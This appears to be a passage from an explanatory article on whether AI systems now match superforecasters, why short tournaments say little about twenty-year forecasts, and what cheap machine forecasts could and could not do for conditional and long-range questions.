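In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on another test, ForecastBench. But the Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to this old baseline and to comparing AI systems with superforecasters who hadn't worked in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'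 predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. The Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but the Metaculus scores show the same change.

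### From four months to twenty years

A tournament can test hundreds of forecasts in a season, but success there says little about who is right about 2046. Suppose two forecasters disagree about an invention. One thinks it has a 0.1% chance of arriving in any given month, and the other thinks 0.5%. (The numbers are made up.)

| Period | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 0.4% | 2% |
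| Twenty years | 21% | 70% |

Both forecasters would say that the invention almost certainly won't arrive within four months. If it doesn't, the first beats the second by only 1.6 points on the Metaculus scale, a difference that variation in their scores on other questions could easily hide. Yet a government might do nothing about a 21% chance and spend heavily to prepare for a 70% chance.

Short-term questions also reward people for expecting little change. Little usually changes in four months, but over twenty years small changes add up, and someone may invent something nobody had thought of. A forecaster could win every season by predicting little change and still have no idea what AI will do to the economy by 2046.

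The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 early questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so a policymaker can't decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe by picking the people who forecast 2024 best. The next questions come due in 2030 and will still only test forecasts over eight years. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

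Tetlock and his colleagues followed forecasts for up to 25 years, but the forecasts were about slow changes in world politics, and the forecasters were all human. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

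### What cheap forecasts could do

A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. One from FutureSearch, one of the startups, takes about ten minutes and costs a few dollars. The $250,000 a year assumed earlier for one AI forecaster would buy 50,000 machine forecasts at $5 each, or 25 from the human team at $10,000 each.

Because AI systems can make so many forecasts, researchers could use them to study neglected questions. Nobody in Kokotajlo's small group was an expert on China, but an AI system can read Chinese company reports as easily as English ones and update a forecast of the country's computing power every day. Researchers could also ask it the same question in twenty wordings to test whether its answers depend on the wording as much as those of Grace's respondents did.

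Many of the questions governments want answered are conditional, such as what would happen to wages if they taxed AI companies. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before the November post, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People at the Institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

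Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about causes. If voters elect the opposition because the economy is already weak, an opposition victory will predict a weak economy without causing one. An AI system could try to separate causation from correlation by forecasting a thousand combinations of circumstances, which no human team would have time for. To check whether this works, the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload an old position, change one thing and watch what follows. Researchers can't rerun real events this way, so good results in the game would be encouraging but not conclusive.

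AI systems may also offer a way to test long-range forecasting without waiting decades. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all information about modern events from an AI system and then asking it to forecast them. A system with no information from after 2000 could forecast 2025, and researchers could score the forecast immediately. They could then change the method and run the test again, which nobody can do with a person. But one stray document from 2010 could spoil the test, and a system trained only on older texts might be much less capable than current ones. The method that worked best for 2000 to 2025 might fail for the next 25 years.

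AI systems seem to be as cautious as human forecasters when they forecast AI progress. Telling them to assume fast progress doesn't fix this. People at the Institute said that an AI system with this instruction just gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. Running a thousand copies wouldn't help much either, because many forecasting systems use the same few language models and are likely to make the same mistakes.

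Cheap forecasts also can't replace people who find new evidence. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, relied on private company records and staff interviews. A forecasting system limited to public sources could have estimated the speed-up for a few dollars, but its estimate would have depended on guesses about what those records contained.
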